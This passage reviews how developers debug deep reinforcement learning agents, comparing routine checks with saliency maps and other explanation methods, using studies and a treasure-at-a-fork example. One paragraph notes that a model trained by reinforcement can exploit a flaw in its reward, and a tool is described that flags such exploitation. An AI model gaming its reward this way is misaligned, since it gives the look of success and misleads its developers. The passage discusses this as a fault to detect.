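A developer can still investigate an agent in many ways without explanation techniques. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice as trial and error, which experienced developers guide by intuition. Faults often make the agent behave badly without producing an error message. Monitoring tools such as TensorBoard plot rewards and other quantities during training, but the developer has to interpret the plots.

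*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that developers test the environment before adjusting any settings, and check the logs of rewards and actions before trying a different algorithm. It also includes short programs for routine checks. One gives a warning if the standard deviation of scores across runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run) is more than 30 percent of their average. Another, for an agent that manages a computer network, flags episodes with a high reward but too many lost data packets.

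Recordings show behavior that a learning curve doesn't. The replay tool in *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, shows each observation alongside the model's written reasoning, its action and the reward. A developer can see whether a rising score comes from better navigation, and whether an agent with a flat score keeps repeating an action that leaves it stuck.

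*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement, warns that a model can also raise its reward by exploiting a flaw in it, which makes the plot look like success. The guide advises developers to log each component of the reward separately and to track quantities that the reward should not affect, such as answer length. Keeping every log takes a lot of storage, so it suggests storing all the test runs and, if necessary, only a sample of the training runs.

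The developers of the search agent in *SearchArt* (2026) automated part of this work. Their software compares successful and unsuccessful runs, looks for invalid tool calls and repeated behaviour, and flags possible exploitation of the reward. They used the results to revise the reward and the training. As such tools improve, they will be a stronger alternative to explanation techniques than inspecting graphs by hand.

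These ordinary methods would work well at the fork. A plot would show the agent's reward per episode levelling off at 1, although the developer knows that a treasure worth 10 is available. From there she could proceed as follows:

1. She reads the rewards that reached the learning algorithm. If the log contains a 10 for the large treasure, nothing has clipped the rewards, and the agent has found the treasure at least once.
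2. She writes a behavioural test that places the large treasure at different distances and records which treasure the agent takes. It takes the large one at two steps but not at three, so it can probably tell the treasure from the wall.
3. She now suspects that the agent gives too little value to delayed rewards. She changes the discount factor to 0.99, trains the agent again and repeats the test.

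The developer has dealt with clipping, exploration and perception, and then confirmed the cause, without using any XRL technique. Most of the work is thinking of the right test, as it was with the query tool.

Retraining gives the strongest evidence on this list but often takes the most computing. One survey participant complained to Nikanjam and colleagues that performance could vary greatly from one seed to another, so a single successful run is weak evidence. Suppose a run takes 10 hours and the developer uses five seeds. Testing one change then takes 50 hours of computing, and testing a separate remedy for each of the four possible faults takes 200. An explanation that ruled out two of the faults in advance would save 100 of those hours, but reading the log and writing the behavioural test would rule out three.

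### Which faults do these methods catch?

Studies of real faults suggest that routine checks would catch many of them. Nikanjam and colleagues examined 761 forum posts and code-repository issues and found 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning, which they sorted into 11 types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers whether they had encountered each type and how hard it was to detect or fix. The last column of the table lists a possible routine check for some of these types.

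| Fault | Had met it (of 19) | Called it hard (of 19) | Routine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 17 | 13 | Log the share of random actions |
| Network updated at the wrong intervals | 16 | 12 | Log every update |
| Badly set exploration rate | 17 | 11 | Plot the rate during training |
| End of episode missing or wrong | 11 | 4 | Play one episode and print the end signal |
| Environment not reset or closed properly | 12 | 0 | Test the start of a second episode |

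Thirteen of the 19 called missing exploration hard to diagnose, although the log that reveals it is trivial to produce. The difficulty is in suspecting it, because an agent can get stuck at a low reward for many reasons. A saliency map would not help much, since it shows what the trained network responds to, not which actions the agent failed to try.

Software can automate some of these checks. Nikanjam and colleagues wrote a program that examines the code of a DQN agent without running it. On 21 faulty programs, 15 of which contained faults that the researchers had planted, it found 75 percent of the faults and raised no false alarms. A tool like this takes a developer almost no effort to use, but it can miss a poorly chosen setting, such as a discount factor of 0.3, because the code is still valid.

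Bouchoucha and colleagues developed RLExplorer, a tool that monitors an agent during training for symptoms such as a sudden fall in exploration or repeated sequences of actions. When it detects a symptom, it displays a warning with likely causes and remedies. On 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, it diagnosed faults in 83 percent of cases. In a separate study, 15 practitioners found 3.6 times as many faults with the tool as by manual debugging. Its default thresholds are based on trial and error and expert advice, so developers may need to adjust them for unusual tasks.

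At the fork, however, RLExplorer might mislead the developer. The trained agent takes the same path every time, and the tool treats repeated paths as a sign that an agent is stuck and needs to explore more. Its check on the training targets would probably find nothing wrong, because the agent applies the formula correctly but with the wrong discount factor. She might then spend days improving the agent's exploration.

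A later, larger study by Thomas and colleagues covers more of the faults people meet when using reliable, ready-made algorithms. The 48 types it lists include rewards that come too rarely, rewards that don't account for some possible behaviour, observations that omit necessary information and badly scaled inputs. Ordinary logs are less conclusive for these faults, because each number can be correct while the design is wrong. Some explanations might help. A chart of the reward's parts could show that one outweighs the rest, and a Shapley value near zero could show that the agent ignores an important input. However, a saliency map can't highlight information that is missing from the observation.

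Behavioural tests can miss faults too, and muPRL, a tool by Thomas and colleagues, checks for this. It plants a known fault, such as an altered discount factor, and retrains the agent with the same random seeds as the original, so that each healthy agent is paired with a faulty one. It then runs both agents in each pair on the developer's tests. If their success rates do not differ significantly in at least half of the pairs, the tests have missed the fault. At the fork, tests that always put the large treasure two steps away would miss a discount factor of 0.3, because the healthy and faulty agents would both pass.

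Improving a test this way takes a lot of computing. Thomas and colleagues trained 10 original agents for each task and algorithm, and tried up to five versions of each planted fault. With 10 faulty agents per version, one kind of fault can require 60 trained agents, including the originals, or 600 hours of computing if each agent takes 10 hours. A developer might accept that for a safety-critical system but would not for a hobby project.

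### When does an explanation pay for itself?

A simple rule can help a developer decide. An explanation is worth its cost if:

added chance of finding the fault × hours of work saved > hours the explanation costs

Suppose an explanation takes two hours to produce, read and check, and raises the chance of finding a fault by 10 percentage points. The expected saving is one hour if finding the fault would save 10 hours of work, and 10 hours if it would save 100. The explanation is therefore worth producing only if finding the fault would save more than 20 hours.

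These numbers are invented, and a developer seldom knows in advance how long a fault will take to find. But the rule suggests that she should start with quick checks and turn to explanations if those don't find the fault. It also shows why she might install an explanation tool before she needs it. If installation takes up 90 minutes of the two hours, each later explanation takes only 30 minutes. On a series of 10-hour faults, each use then saves a net half hour, so three uses make up for the installation time.

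The risk of a misleading explanation can eliminate the benefit. Suppose that, on the 100-hour fault, the explanation has a 20 percent chance of sending the developer after the wrong cause for 40 hours. That adds an expected eight hours to the original two, which cancels the expected saving of 10 hours. A method with a modest success rate therefore has to be fairly reliable as well as quick to use.

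The added chance also depends on what she would otherwise do with the two hours. If watching recordings for that long would raise her chance by 12 points, she should watch the recordings first. A developer at work always has other things to try, so an experiment that compares an explanation with no help at all doesn't show whether the explanation is the best use of her time.

### Systems that need no explanation

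Explaining some systems may not be worth the effort. Saeed and Omlin say this can be so when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system well in practice. Their example of the second is machines that sort post by postal code. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) similarly argues that detailed explanations of why Netflix recommended a television series would bring little benefit to society for their cost.

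Sarkar thinks discussions of explainability focus too much on dramatic uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, when most technology does mundane work. He cites interviews and diary studies in which users of media recommendations and search suggestions rarely wanted explanations and could understand the systems without them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that requiring an explanation of every decision could make systems less efficient and favour worse ones that are easier to explain.

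These arguments mainly concern explanations for users and the public. A developer may have good reason to examine a recommender system that no user wants explained, because a fault in it could waste weeks of her work or lose her company a lot of revenue. The work an explanation saves matters more to her than users' curiosity.

Sarkar accepts that going without an explanation may cost more than providing one. If a fault reaches the public, the developer's rule should count the harm as well as the hours of debugging. Suppose that a fault would take only 10 hours to find, but missing it would cost the company the equivalent of 500 hours. Raising the chance of finding it by 10 percentage points is then worth about 50 hours, far more than the two hours an explanation might take. Beaudouin and colleagues likewise expect the benefits of explanation to grow with the harm an algorithm could do.

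The exemption for well-tested systems needs particular care with agents, because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets, whereas a postal sorter meets much the same kinds of handwriting every day. A developer could test the agent at thousands of forks with the large treasure one or two steps away, see it choose correctly every time and conclude that it needed no explanation. The agent would still choose the wrong treasure when the large one was three steps away.

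## Do the explanations describe the agent correctly?

At the fork, anyone can check a saliency map against the Q-values, because there are only two and both are known. A developer with a real network has nothing like this to check against. She can judge whether a map looks sensible, but that doesn't tell her whether it is correct.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, give an example of a false result from a system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console in software so that a program can calculate how a small change in one part affects another. In *Space Invaders*, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the simplest calculation of the joystick's influence on the screen gives exactly zero. This happens because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which a tiny change doesn't shift. A saliency map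 based on this calculation would show that the joystick does nothing. Anyone who has played the game would see that this is wrong, but nobody understands a trained network well enough to catch a similar error there. Researchers could use the rebuilt console to score explanation methods against the truth, though Maier and colleagues have not yet used it to study a trained agent.

Another way to check a map is to compare it with human judgement. Puri and colleagues compared the chess pieces their method highlighted with those that human experts considered important. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that this measures whether the map agrees with human reasoning, not with the agent's. The objection matters most for debugging. At the fork, a person would probably call the large treasure the most important thing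 on the screen, but a correct map of the faulty agent would not highlight the treasure and so would score poorly.

Tests of faithfulness therefore usually change the game, the screen or the network, and check whether the agent or the explanation responds as it should.

### Forty-six claims about agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims based on the maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence from an experiment.

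One of the other 43 claims was Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had learned a fixed series of moves. This may well be true, but they did not change the opponent's play to see whether the winning shot stopped working. Another claim was that an agent playing the submarine game *Seaquest* had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

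One of the three tested claims shows the kind of test the untested claims lacked. Researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its route through *Ms. Pac-Man*, so they placed an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in three parts: what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what the agent does as a result. A claim in this form implies a prediction. For example, if an agent has learned to recognise a certain kind of object, the highlight should move with the object.

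They tested such predictions with ToyBox, which provides versions of several Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. This changes the game itself, so the game could draw the altered screens. They trained agents on *Breakout* and *Amidar* and made maps with three methods, including Greydanus and colleagues' blurring and a method that hides whole objects.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks and the tunnel sideways. The highlight faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.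 The highlight depended on the tunnel's position, so it was not evidence that the agent had learned about tunnels in general.

In *Amidar*, the player has to cover a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player, which suggested that the agent was using the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on how the score was changed. The brightness of the score hardly changed. In the maps made by hiding whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27.

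This result supports the map more than Atrey and colleagues suggest. The map indicated that the agent was sensitive to the score display, a surprising finding that proved correct. But it did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm.

The last claim, based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close, was that the agent had learned to look out for nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blurring method showed a weak correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, between -0.19 and -0.32 for each of the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or further away themselves, the correlations ranged from -0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. This suggests that the enemies' distance did not cause the difference in brightness seen in ordinary play.

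None of the three claims held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool. A map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but confirming it takes an experiment. Researchers seem to have been slow to move beyond this use. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for agents as mainly exploratory, and aims to make them more systematic by measuring how an agent's attention shifts during training.

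Three claims in two games are too few to show how many of the 46 were false. Atrey and colleagues formed their hypotheses by watching for popular or unusual behaviour, so they may have picked doubtful ones. The *Breakout* test checked whether the highlight followed the tunnel, not whether the agent still aimed at it.

A map can be accurate even when a claim based on it is false. The network may have responded to a tunnel in one place and not in another, in which case people misinterpreted an accurate map. Similarly, at the fork, a developer might see the small treasure correctly highlighted and wrongly conclude that the agent always takes the nearest treasure.

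### A hint hidden in the screen

The best evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from agents with a known flaw. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games to show the move that a strong agent would make. They trained some agents to copy the strong agent's moves with these hints, and trained control agents the same way but with random values in the hint pixels. Both kinds learned to play at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because the agents with real hints were responding to the hint pixels.

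They then showed videos of one agent of each kind playing *Breakout* to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them. The table shows how many students chose each answer when asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| The agent that relied on hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

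The students also said what they thought each agent mainly looked at. Without maps, 21 of the 31 thought the agent that relied on hints was using the ball, but with maps, 21 named the hint pixels.

Every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing. That is unlikely to explain most of it, because students generally said they had changed their minds when they saw the agent attend to "the green dots". A bigger limitation is that the flaw was very easy to see on a map, because the hints never moved and had nothing to do with the rest of the game. The agents had also learned by copying another agent's moves, not from reward.

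These results are compatible with Atrey and colleagues' findings. Blurring pixels directly tests whether the agent relies on them. The claim that the agent aims at tunnels is about a concept, and blurring one tunnel on one screen tests very little of it. A saliency map is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who suspects that her agent is using something it shouldn't, such as a score display, but a poor way to establish what strategy the agent has learned.

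### Scrambling the weights

By 2021 there were several ways to make a saliency map, but Huber and colleagues knew of no study that had computationally compared their faithfulness for reinforcement learning agents. They compared five methods that hide parts of the screen. Three were Greydanus and colleagues' blurring, SARFA and LIME. The other two were Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one small square at a time with a plain colour, and RISE, which hides many random combinations of areas and averages the results. They tested the methods on DQN agents for *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Space Invaders*, *Frostbite* and *Breakout*, using 1,000 screens from each game.

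The first test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that describes what the network has learned should change a great deal as those weights are replaced. If it barely changes, it must be showing something else, such as the outlines of objects on the screen.

Most of the methods passed. Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method did not, because its maps changed too little when the output layer was scrambled, although this layer most directly affects the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the method's formula, which adds up the changes in the scores of all the actions. When they counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that such maps highlight things irrelevant to the particular move.

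LIME also seemed to fail, but on only one of three similarity measures, and the fault was probably in that measure rather than in LIME. LIME divides the screen into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the same value. The blocks were the same before and after scrambling, so their edges still matched, and the measure was sensitive to edges.

A method can pass this test and still be wrong, because its maps could change with the weights yet still highlight the wrong things every time. Huber and colleagues used the test only to identify methods that don't work at all.

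### Uncovering the screen

Their other test starts with the whole screen hidden and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output for the chosen action should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve of that output, and maps with random rankings provide a baseline.

Hiding pixels requires choosing what to replace them with, and Huber and colleagues tried both black and random noise. They also measured two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage. The Q-value largely reflects how good the agent's situation is, whatever it does next. The advantage is how much the value of the chosen action exceeds the situation's overall value.

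No method did consistently well, even though Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find the best ones for each method. SARFA usually scored best on the advantage when pixels were covered with black. When they were covered with noise, the random maps scored better on the advantage than every method in the main comparison for *Frostbite* and *Space Invaders*.

The choice of colour could reverse a result completely. The table gives average scores on the Q-value for *Ms. Pac-Man*, where higher is better.

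| Map | Test hides pixels with black | Test hides pixels with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

With black squares, the method is far better than chance on one test and worse than chance on the other. With grey squares, the results are reversed. The scores also varied widely from screen to screen. Each map seems to show only how the network reacts to one kind of damage, which is narrower than showing what matters to the agent. Black squares are probably more informative in these games, because most of the backgrounds are close to black, so blacking out an object nearly removes it.

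### Several scores at once

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built a standard set of such tests. It covers six games and seven explanation methods, and most of its agents receive a list of numbers instead of a picture. It has four scores for faithfulness:

- How often the agent chooses the same action after zeros replace the features marked important (lower is better).
- The same after zeros replace the unimportant features (higher is better).
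- How much the agent's output changes when a little random noise disturbs the important features (higher is better).
- The same for the unimportant features (lower is better).

A fifth score measures whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. It doesn't measure correctness, because a wrong explanation can also be stable.

The best method depended on the score. Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. In the four games with lists of numbers as input, it came first on seven of the eight comparisons that used zeros but was only average on those that used noise. On cart-pole, disturbing the features it rated unimportant with noise changed the agent's output more (0.522) than disturbing those it rated important (0.452), the reverse of what a correct rating would produce.

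For the other six methods, tested on the game *Flappy Bird*, zeroing the features marked as important changed the agent's action less often than zeroing those marked as unimportant.

Xiong and colleagues blame TabularSHAP's average results on the noise scores, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. They may be right, but replacing features with zeros is also flawed. In cart-pole, an angle of zero means the pole is upright, so a zero gives the agent a false, favorable reading instead of withholding the angle. Xiong and colleagues also ranked the features in two ways and reported whichever gave the better result, which makes all the methods look somewhat more faithful than they would in ordinary use.

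Scores also disagree for explanations of models other than agents. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that such tests are sensitive to how large an area they alter, what they replace it with and which output they measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) covers explainable AI in general. It puts the criteria in a common mathematical form so that researchers can see which choices lead the criteria to rank explanations differently. This should make disagreements easier to understand, but developers still won't know from it which score to believe.

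### Screens the agent never sees

One reason for the disagreement is that most of these tests give the network inputs it would never receive in play. *Ms. Pac-Man* never produces a screen that is half noise, so the network was never trained on one, and its output there may be close to arbitrary. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the real one. For image classifiers, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common scores based on altered images often fail to distinguish real maps from random ones, and suggests that unnatural images may be a cause.

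Changing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. But it requires a simulator in which the developer can move objects, and someone has to decide which changes to make.

Even a natural change can give a misleading score if the agent is faulty. Suppose the developer uses the removal test that Cheng and colleagues describe and takes away the small treasure, which the map correctly marks as the main influence. The agent now sees only the large treasure, walks down the long corridor and collects 10 instead of 1. Because its performance improves, a test that requires a drop in performance would reject a correct map. She would do better to check whether the agent's choice changes.

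### From one action to a plan

All the tests so far concern single decisions. Researchers who train a readable policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate a network usually want to know how well it describes the agent's behaviour as a whole. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures this as the percentage of situations in which the readable policy and the network choose the same action. This is easy to compute but counts every situation equally. If one situation in 50 is a fork and the rest are corridor with one sensible move, a tree that disagreed with the network at every fork but matched it everywhere else would still score 98 percent.

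In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in words, including answers to questions about an agent's plans. They trained three agents with different goals in Crafter, an open-world game about surviving and making tools. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A language model then answered 41 questions about the agents, such as why one had made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

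To score an answer, a language model turns it into five predictions. Each prediction names a change to the situation and the action the agent should then take. A program makes the change, runs the agent and checks whether the prediction was right. This is close to Atrey and colleagues' method, except that a language model works out what each claim implies instead of a researcher.

| How the answer was produced | Share of predictions that were right |
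|---|---|
| Language model with no information from explanation tools | 0.14 |
| Language model with explanation tools | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Raw output of several explanation tools, with no language model | 0.20 |
| Language model that tests its claims on the agent before answering | 0.46 |

The language model's answers were fluent and relevant in every version, so a reader could not have told good answers from bad by their style. Explanation tools such as SHAP hardly improved accuracy, but testing each claim did improve it. If a draft said that an agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system could remove the iron and see whether the agent still made the pickaxe. Only asking the model to reflect on its draft left the score at 0.18.

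The tested answers still produced wrong predictions more than half the time. Their advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the system checks its claims with the same kind of edit that the scoring uses. And since the predictions depend on the answer, a cautious answer can lead to predictions that are easier to get right. Kim and colleagues did not check whether these answers helped people predict what the agents would do.

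Ten of the 41 questions were about plans. The system that tested its claims scored 0.48 on these, and no other approach scored above 0.17. But the scoring covers only the agent's next action after each change, so an answer could get all five predictions right and still be wrong about what the agent will do 20 steps later. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robot-control models that write out their reasoning before acting, has a similar limit. It checks whether the stages of the reasoning agree with each other and with the action, and notes that a model could pass every check without having acted for the reasons it wrote down.

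An explanation that forecasts what will happen is easier to check, because the developer can let the agent keep playing and compare the forecast with the result. At the fork, she could force the agent into the long corridor in a simulator and record its rewards. The agent would receive a reward of 10 at the fifth step, where Towers and colleagues' reward forecast had an entry of 0.024. The matching timing would confirm that the forecast described the right event, and discounting would explain why the entry is smaller than 10.

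## Do explanations help people predict what an agent will do?

Researchers can test whether a correct explanation is also useful by asking people questions with right answers about an agent, and comparing those who saw an explanation with those who did not.

### Questions with right answers

Gyevnar and Towers describe five such measures for explanations that are meant to help with debugging. Each has drawbacks:

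- Participants predict the agent's next action. Researchers can check the answer by running the agent, but it may be easy to guess, and one action out of thousands says little about what the agent is trying to achieve.
- Participants choose the agent's goal from a list. To set this up, researchers have to write several reward functions and train an agent on each one.
- Participants predict the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. This suits long tasks, but there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label each situation by hand.
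- Participants say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Anyone can check whether a change works, but finding the smallest one takes a lot of computing. The measure is also a poor test of counterfactual explanations, because they usually contain the answer.
- Researchers time the answers. This is easy to do alongside the other measures, but the times are very noisy.

An explanation also can't contain the answer to the test question, so researchers can't ask people to predict an agent's next action if the explanation mentions that action.

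Asking people what would change the agent's action at the fork is the most likely way to reveal the fault. Someone who believes the agent always takes the nearest treasure can usually predict its next action, and someone who says its goal is to collect treasure is right. Most studies, however, have asked about actions or goals. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), for example, describes an early test of whether saliency maps let people predict Pac-Man's next move.

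### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than testing whether it helps them predict what an agent will do, and researchers still rely on people's opinions. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a method that draws graphs of cause and effect in a strategy game. The paper's evidence that the method helps people is an exploratory study in which experts said they found it useful. Gyevnar and Towers accept that such opinions show what people prefer and might adopt, but point out that ratings also depend on who answers and how the questions are worded.

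An experiment outside reinforcement learning shows that ratings can be misleading. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, a third of the participants received a real reason, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later. Another third received an empty one, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run, and the rest received no explanation. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

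People who had received real reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had received empty reasons and 2.87 for those who had received none. But the real-reason and empty-reason groups were about equally satisfied with the AI assistant, differing by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. People's ratings of the practice session depended more on how well they did than on which explanations they had seen.

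The real reasons helped modestly. Participants given them were clearly more accurate than those given empty ones. They were also more accurate than participants given no explanation, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.07), although they earned significantly more in accuracy bonuses. A study that compared only the two kinds of explanation would have overstated the benefit of the real reasons.

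### Which goal is this agent pursuing?

Few studies have put several kinds of explanation to the same test. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, did this with the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They trained four DQN agents, each with a different reward:

- +1 for each dot it ate.
- +1 for each energy pill it ate, and for each ghost it ate while the pill's effect lasted.
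- +0.5 for every step it survived.
- -0.5 for every step it stayed alive, so that it learned to lose its life quickly.

They recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw a game screen with an explanation of an agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each participant did this four times with each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers for each kind. The last four columns of the table show how many of the about 100 answers for each goal were correct.

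| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar earlier situation | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Reward forecast, with a summary in words | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

Guessing would get 25 percent of answers right on average, and usually between 21 and 29 percent in a set of 400. So people could have matched the results for the saliency map and the next-action sentence by guessing. With the videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right. At most nine did with any other method, and about five would have by guessing.

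The videos did best, but they are also the closest of the four to watching the agent play. No group watched ordinary recordings, so the study cannot show whether searching for a similar situation adds anything to the replays a developer already has. The videos also worked badly for some goals. People who saw the dot-eating agent chose pills and ghosts 46 times and the correct answer 41 times.

### One negative number

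The reward forecast's 34.9 percent accuracy comes largely from the agent that tried to lose its life. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs alone. For the other three agents, accuracy was about 30 percent.

Even that 30 percent overstates what people learned from the forecasts. When the forecast showed positive rewards, participants seldom chose "lose a life", so they were mostly choosing among three goals. Of the 275 times they chose one of those three, they were right 89 times, or 32 percent, and random guessing among three goals would be right 33 percent of the time. People seem to have learned from the forecasts only whether the rewards were positive or negative.

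Yet a forecast also shows when an agent expects rewards. The surviving agent should expect about the same reward at every step, the dot-eating agent a reward every few steps, and the agent that hunts pills and ghosts only an occasional one. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a longer account of the study, suggests that most participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect these patterns to the agents' goals. Participants were given a summary of each forecast written by a language model, but several still said they found the forecasts difficult. A developer who had written the reward functions might do much better, so this is the result I least expect to carry over to developers.

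### Consistent errors from saliency maps

After seeing a saliency map, people's most common answer about what the agent was trying to do was wrong for all four agents. They most often mistook both the dot-eating agent and the surviving agent for the one that hunted pills and ghosts, and mistook the hunting agent for the surviving one. Some of these answers led by so little that the difference could be due to chance. The clearest error was with the agent that tried to lose its life, which 37 people thought was eating dots and only 16 identified correctly.

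Towers and colleagues suggest that the network responded to different parts of the screen than people expected for an agent with a given goal. A saliency map also doesn't show how the agent will act toward the things the map highlights. For example, a ghost could be equally bright on the maps for an agent that avoids ghosts and one that runs into them.

People also favoured some answers over others. When they saw only the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "pills and ghosts" only 59 times. Some of the 46 correct answers for the surviving agent must come from this preference. Towers also found that agents with different goals shared a best action in nine of the 20 game situations, so in those nine people could not have told all the agents apart from the next action alone.

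### Confidence without accuracy

Participants rated their confidence in each answer. With the saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and got 24 percent of those right. With the next-action sentences, their very confident answers were right only 21 percent of the time, less often than their other answers. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones. However, four of the five people who were very unconfident about a video were right. Across all the methods, people who were more confident on average were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.16).

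Ratings of understanding were not a good indicator of accuracy either. On a five-point scale, participants rated the next-action sentences 3.50 and the videos 3.56, although accuracy with the videos was 24 percentage points higher. The reward forecast ranked second for accuracy but last for confidence, ease and understanding. Ratings alone would therefore have favoured the next-action sentences over the forecast, even though participants predicted more accurately with the forecast.

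For three of the four methods, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long. With the next-action sentences, correct answers took longer, perhaps because people were working out which goals the action would serve. But this difference may be luck, because with four such tests there is almost a one in five chance that at least one will look significant even if no real difference exists.

### Better descriptions, but not better predictions

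*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward decomposition, separately and together. The participants were 124 students from outside computer science who had never taken an AI course, and each spent two hours in a laboratory. They followed an agent that controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects.

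At each decision point, the students predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, bar charts of the agent's expected reward from each source, both, or no explanation. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could only help them predict later decisions. At the end, each student described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

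Students who saw both the charts and the saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Students who saw only one of the two did not do significantly better than the control group, but this does not show that both together are better than the charts alone. Anderson and colleagues also compared all the students who saw charts with all those who did not, and the students who saw charts wrote significantly better descriptions (p = 0.01). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.09).

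The marking may have favoured students who saw charts of the agent's expected score. Students earned a quarter of the marks for each of four basic ideas, one of which was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 students who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the charts.

Explanations that improved how students described the agent did not improve how well they predicted its actions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and every group tended to do badly when the agent acted counter-intuitively. At three decisions, students with both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. One control student correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while students with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the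 other three groups combined.

The charts did reveal an error in the agent's values that would interest a developer. The agent expected large penalties for hitting its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its values while taking some random actions, which sometimes hit friendly targets, and the values still reflected those hits after the random actions stopped. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly target if it had another option, so the error would be hard to find by watching it play. The eight students who noticed it had all seen the charts.

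### What does the agent care about most?

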